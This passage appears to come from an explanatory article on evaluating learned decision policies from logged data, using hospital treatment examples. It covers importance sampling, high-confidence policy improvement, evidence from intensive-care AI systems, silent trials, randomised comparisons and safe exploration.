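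In Jiang and Xie's problem with two actions and a single recurring state, 500 ten-step records of random actions contain 5,000 decisions and about 2,500 examples of each action. This is ample for evaluating any policy, even if no complete record matches it. Fitted-Q evaluation can use these examples because it assumes the Markov property.

| Method | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
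| Importance sampling | The experts' probabilities are right, and they sometimes take every action the policy would take | A few records dominate the result in long sequences |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same | Small bias, and still few useful records |
| Doubly robust | Either the value model or the experts' probabilities are right, and the experts try the policy's actions | Large variance if the model is poor and the sequence is long |
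| Fitted-Q evaluation | The state includes everything relevant, the data cover the states and actions the policy would visit, and the model can fit each round's targets | Bias that more data may not remove |

Importance sampling does not need the Markov property, so it can be the better choice for short sequences with incomplete states. But unobserved confounders bias all four methods, so agreement between the methods does not rule out confounding.

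### Proposing on one part and testing on the other

If an analyst finds and tests a policy on the same records, a policy that did well on them by chance can pass the test, an example of the winner's curse.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, deal with this by splitting the data. The user chooses the lowest acceptable value and the permitted risk δ. The method then has three steps:

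1. Use a fifth of the records to find a single candidate policy.
2. Use the remaining records to calculate a lower bound on its value with confidence 1 − δ.
3. Return the candidate if the bound is at or above the acceptable value. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", which leaves the existing policy in place.

Suppose the hospital splits its 1,000 patients this way, with the same proportions of treatments and recoveries in both parts. If the candidate is to give everyone B, the test part contains 80 patients on B, 60 of whom recovered. An exact 95% lower bound on B's recovery rate is about 66%, which is above the doctors' 61.7%, so B passes. If the candidate is to give everyone C, the test part contains eight patients on C, six of whom recovered. C fails because its lower bound is 40%, which is below the doctors' rate.

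This example treats the doctors' rate as known, although its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The search can also waste the test on a bad candidate. The first part has only two patients on C, and if C's true rate is 40%, there is a 16% chance that both recovered. To reduce this problem, Thomas and colleagues look for candidates they predict will pass the test, not just those with the highest estimates.

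They compared three ways of calculating the bound: an inequality that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, Student's t-test, and a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. On simulated data with a few very large values, as importance sampling tends to produce, the inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, and the bootstrap's error rate stayed near the permitted 5%. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the inequality could support a change after 900 runs. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the original policy reduced this to 400.

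The guarantee requires future cases to follow the same pattern as past ones. It also requires the old policy's action probabilities, which a hospital has to estimate. It does not protect against missing information, so the harmful treatment in the frailty example would pass.

### Evidence from intensive care

These limitations apply to the hypotension policy that scored better than the doctors. Sharma and colleagues note that learning the policy doesn't require access to the doctors' policy, but evaluating it through off-policy evaluation or a silent trial does. Errors in the estimated probabilities of the doctors' actions affect the score. If a model estimates that doctors take each of three recommended actions half the time, but the true figure is 40%, a matching record gets a weight of 8 instead of about 16.

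The best-known system for sepsis dosing is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018. It inferred doses of fluids and vasopressors from past records, and researchers studied how closely clinicians' actions matched those doses. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* says that such approaches need prospective evaluation before deployment. In 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues urged readers of such studies to ask whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, how much data actually supported its policy, and whether it would behave as intended with new patients.

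Studies still report better outcomes when doctors happened to agree with a learned policy. In a recent study of VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in an external group of 1,011. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned the patients to care guided by VentPilot. Fitted-Q evaluation also favoured the system, but it too used recorded data.

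Agreement with a protocol can be a misleading sign that the protocol helps. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital where doctors were supposed to add the drug vasopressin once a patient needed at least 0.25 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. But withholding vasopressin from patients who never needed that much norepinephrine also counted as following the protocol. Based on the reported figures, only about 36% of the patients treated according to the protocol had reached the threshold, compared with 67% of the others. The difference in mortality remained after adjustment for several measures of illness, but de Nadal warns that it does not establish causality.

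*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that OVISS, a reinforcement learning study, favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading AI studies, advises caution because the apparent reduction in mortality was larger than trials would suggest. In pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).

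*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported on a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. This is probably the trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, which compared thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 in 13 American hospitals. If so, it did not test OVISS directly, because OVISS chose a time for each patient and its median dose was between the two thresholds. Doctors in the trial could also depart from the assigned threshold. But the result is evidence against the simplest reason for adopting the OVISS policy, that starting earlier generally saves lives.

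Prospective data have the same weakness if clinicians choose when to use a system. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters involving TREWS, a system that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it. Clinicians may have responded differently to patients with different chances of survival, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the alert.

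Even a good estimate of a policy's value does not measure the value of showing its advice to doctors, who may not follow it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations appeared better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have meant choosing it 31.8% of the time. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. These results are encouraging evidence that doctors can reject bad advice, but the experiment measured their choices, not patients' recovery.

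### Silent trials and questions to experts

In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. The hospital can check whether the data arrive in time, how often the system recommends a change, and whether current patients resemble those in the record. It can also record how often doctors choose the recommended action anyway, which improves the estimates of how likely they are to choose each action.

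Such checks can find serious faults before the system affects anyone. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, after hospitals had widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, independent researchers found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital could have discovered this before adopting the model by running it silently and comparing its alerts with later diagnoses.

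A silent trial cannot show what happens when doctors follow new advice, because patients still receive the usual treatment. The hospital can make the new records more useful by asking doctors to note frailty, intolerance or any other reason for an unusual choice.

Asking experts about past cases costs less than a trial, and a few well-chosen questions can be enough. Pan and colleagues needed an expert's answers only to tell which of two groups of decisions was the good one. A hospital would learn most from cases where the answer could change its decision, such as patients for whom the policy disagrees with the doctors and the data include many examples of the alternative. Reviewers should see the case before they learn which choice the policy recommends.

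Suppose reviewers look at 20 randomly chosen patients who received B. If an unrecorded reason that reviewers could recognise lay behind at least 20% of such choices, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one example. Finding none would therefore be some reassurance, but reviewers cannot recognise a reason that nobody wrote down or remembers.

### Randomising between treatments

Random assignment solves the missing-information problem because a doctor's private knowledge no longer determines who receives which treatment. In the frailty example, the comparison between two doctors with different habits needed about 10,000 patients for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the hospital randomly assigned patients to A or B, about 400 would be enough.

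This is easiest to justify when doctors have no good reason to prefer one option. Guidelines for vasopressin, for example, allow a wide range of starting doses. The 13-hospital trial used a cluster-crossover design, in which whole hospitals switch between strategies at different times. Every adult patient with septic shock contributes data, and staff need to follow only one strategy at a time.

A trial that finds no difference can also be useful. In comments collected by McMaster Optimal Aging, clinicians discuss a large trial of early septic shock that compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. The trial found no difference in 90-day mortality, so a policy that chose between these strategies would need evidence that certain patients benefit from one of them.

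For the three treatments in the original example, the number of extra patients needed depends on the question. If the hospital only wants C to reach a count of 50, it needs 40 more patients on C. Only 1% of patients currently receive C, so this would take 4,000 new patients. Assigning 40 patients to C directly would be much quicker. If C's true recovery rate is 40%, about nine fewer of them would recover than under usual practice. If the rate is 80%, about seven more would.

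A count of 50 would not show whether C is slightly better than B. For each difference, the table gives the size of a trial with equal groups that has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. It also gives the expected number of recoveries lost compared with giving every patient in the trial the better treatment.

| True recovery rates | Patients per treatment | Patients in total | Recoveries lost |
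|---|---|---|---|
| B 75%, C 40% | 28 | 56 | 10 |
| B 75%, A 60% | 150 | 300 | 23 |
| C 80%, B 75% | 1,090 | 2,180 | 55 |

A smaller difference does less harm to each patient in the trial but more harm in total, because detecting it takes so many more patients. A hospital could therefore begin with a small comparison of B and C, and stop using C if it is clearly worse. It should decide in advance when to look at the results and adjust its statistical tests for the number of looks, since checking repeatedly until a difference appears would raise the risk of a false positive. If the hospital sees only 100 such patients a year, the last trial in the table would take more than 20 years, and it may decide that a possible gain of five points is not worth pursuing alone.

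### Exploring without losing too much

An organisation may prefer to keep its current policy for most cases and explore with the rest. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) studies how to do this when the exploring policy must earn at least a fraction α of the current policy's reward. Without prior information about the rewards, every action must keep at least α times its current probability, because it might be the only action that earns any reward.

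A common approach is to mix the current policy with uniformly random choices. Zhu and Kveton show that this is safe but generally wasteful, because it also adds probability to actions that already have plenty of data. They instead reduce every action's probability to α times its current level and give all the freed probability to the rarest actions. In this procedure, called water-filling, they raise the lowest probability until it equals the next lowest, then raise both together, and so on.

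In their example, the current policy takes three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and α is 0.8. The best safe mixture with uniform exploration changes these probabilities to 20.5%, 31.5% and 48%. Water-filling gives 26%, 26% and 48%, so collecting 50 examples of the rarest action would take about 192 cases instead of 244.

The difference is larger for the hospital, where treatment C is very rare. The table assumes that all three treatments are medically acceptable for every patient included, and that the hospital requires a recovery rate of at least 95% of its current rate.

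| Policy | A | B | C | Patients until 40 more receive C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 89% | 10% | 1% | 4,000 |
| Best safe uniform mixture | 84.55% | 11.87% | 3.58% | 1,116 |
| Water-filling | 84.55% | 9.5% | 5.95% | 672 |

Both exploring policies guarantee an expected recovery rate of at least 58.6%, whatever the treatments' true rates. Water-filling collects the missing data faster, but it can lose more recoveries. If C cures only 40% of patients, water-filling would lose about seven recoveries over 672 patients, while the uniform mixture, which also moves some patients from A to B, would lose about three over 1,116. Zhu and Kveton develop a version that uses known ranges for the rewards, which allows more safe exploration.

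The guarantee covers only the average reward, so a change that meets it can still seriously harm a few people. A hospital should therefore exclude patients who cannot safely receive one of the treatments before it randomises the rest.

### Releasing changes in batches

An organisation that can update its policy more than once can release a small change, collect new records, and use them to choose the next change, instead of trying to find the best policy in a single step. Thomas and colleagues tested a version of their method that does this. With 200 runs of Mountain Car, it reached an average score between 0.7 and 0.86, using the t-test or the bootstrap. Learning once from 200 runs of the original policy gave about 0.6. The repeated version did better because each improved policy produced data that was more relevant to finding the next one.

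In *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that choosing the safest policy at every update can be short-sighted, because it may never collect the data needed for a larger improvement. But bad early policies can drive users away. In the paper's model, each user brings a certain number of users to the next batch. If a tutoring service starts with 1,000 users and each brings 0.9 on average, about 350 remain after ten batches. If each brings 1.1, there are about 2,600. The paper recommends testing several policies at the same time, including a safe earlier one.

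Keeping some cases on the old policy also provides a comparison when conditions change. If recovery rates fall in winter, a hospital that switched everyone in autumn could wrongly blame the new policy. Randomly assigning the cases in each batch to the old or new policy avoids this problem.

The risk of a wrong decision accumulates over repeated tests. With a 5% risk at each of ten releases, the chance of accepting at least one harmful policy could be as high as 50%. Allowing 0.5% per release limits the total to 5%, but each change then needs stronger evidence. Thomas and colleagues often reused earlier test data so they would need fewer samples. They acknowledge that this weakens the formal guarantee, because past test results influence which policies the method considers later. In their experiments, the error rate still stayed below 0.6%.

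### Adopting, deferring or collecting data

The hospital should audit coverage first, because no evaluation method can replace missing choices. It should then ask about hidden information before it trusts a favourable estimate. The table lists the decision each result supports.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The experts almost never tried the alternative | Defer, and collect data only if the possible gain justifies the cost |
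| The alternative has enough records, but a plausible hidden factor could reverse the result | Defer, record the factor in future, and randomise if the options are acceptable |
| The effective sample size is small, or the estimates disagree | Defer, then test a policy with fewer changes or collect more records |
| The lower bound on held-out data is below the experts' value | Defer, and collect more data if the estimated gain is still worth pursuing |
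| The held-out test is favourable and hidden information is unlikely to matter | Run a silent trial, then release the change to a randomly chosen share of cases |
| The randomised comparison shows a worthwhile gain without unacceptable harm | Adopt the change for similar cases and keep monitoring it |
| The randomised comparison shows harm | Return to the old policy |
| The randomised comparison is inconclusive | Continue if the remaining uncertainty justifies the cost; otherwise defer |

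A software company that logs every input and action probability can move from a held-out test to a limited release fairly quickly. The hospital has more reason to suspect that its doctors used information missing from the records, so its next step for treatment B would be a randomised comparison with A. That would need about 300 patients if the 15-point difference is real. The hospital should leave C to the doctors until they have explained why they use it so rarely.
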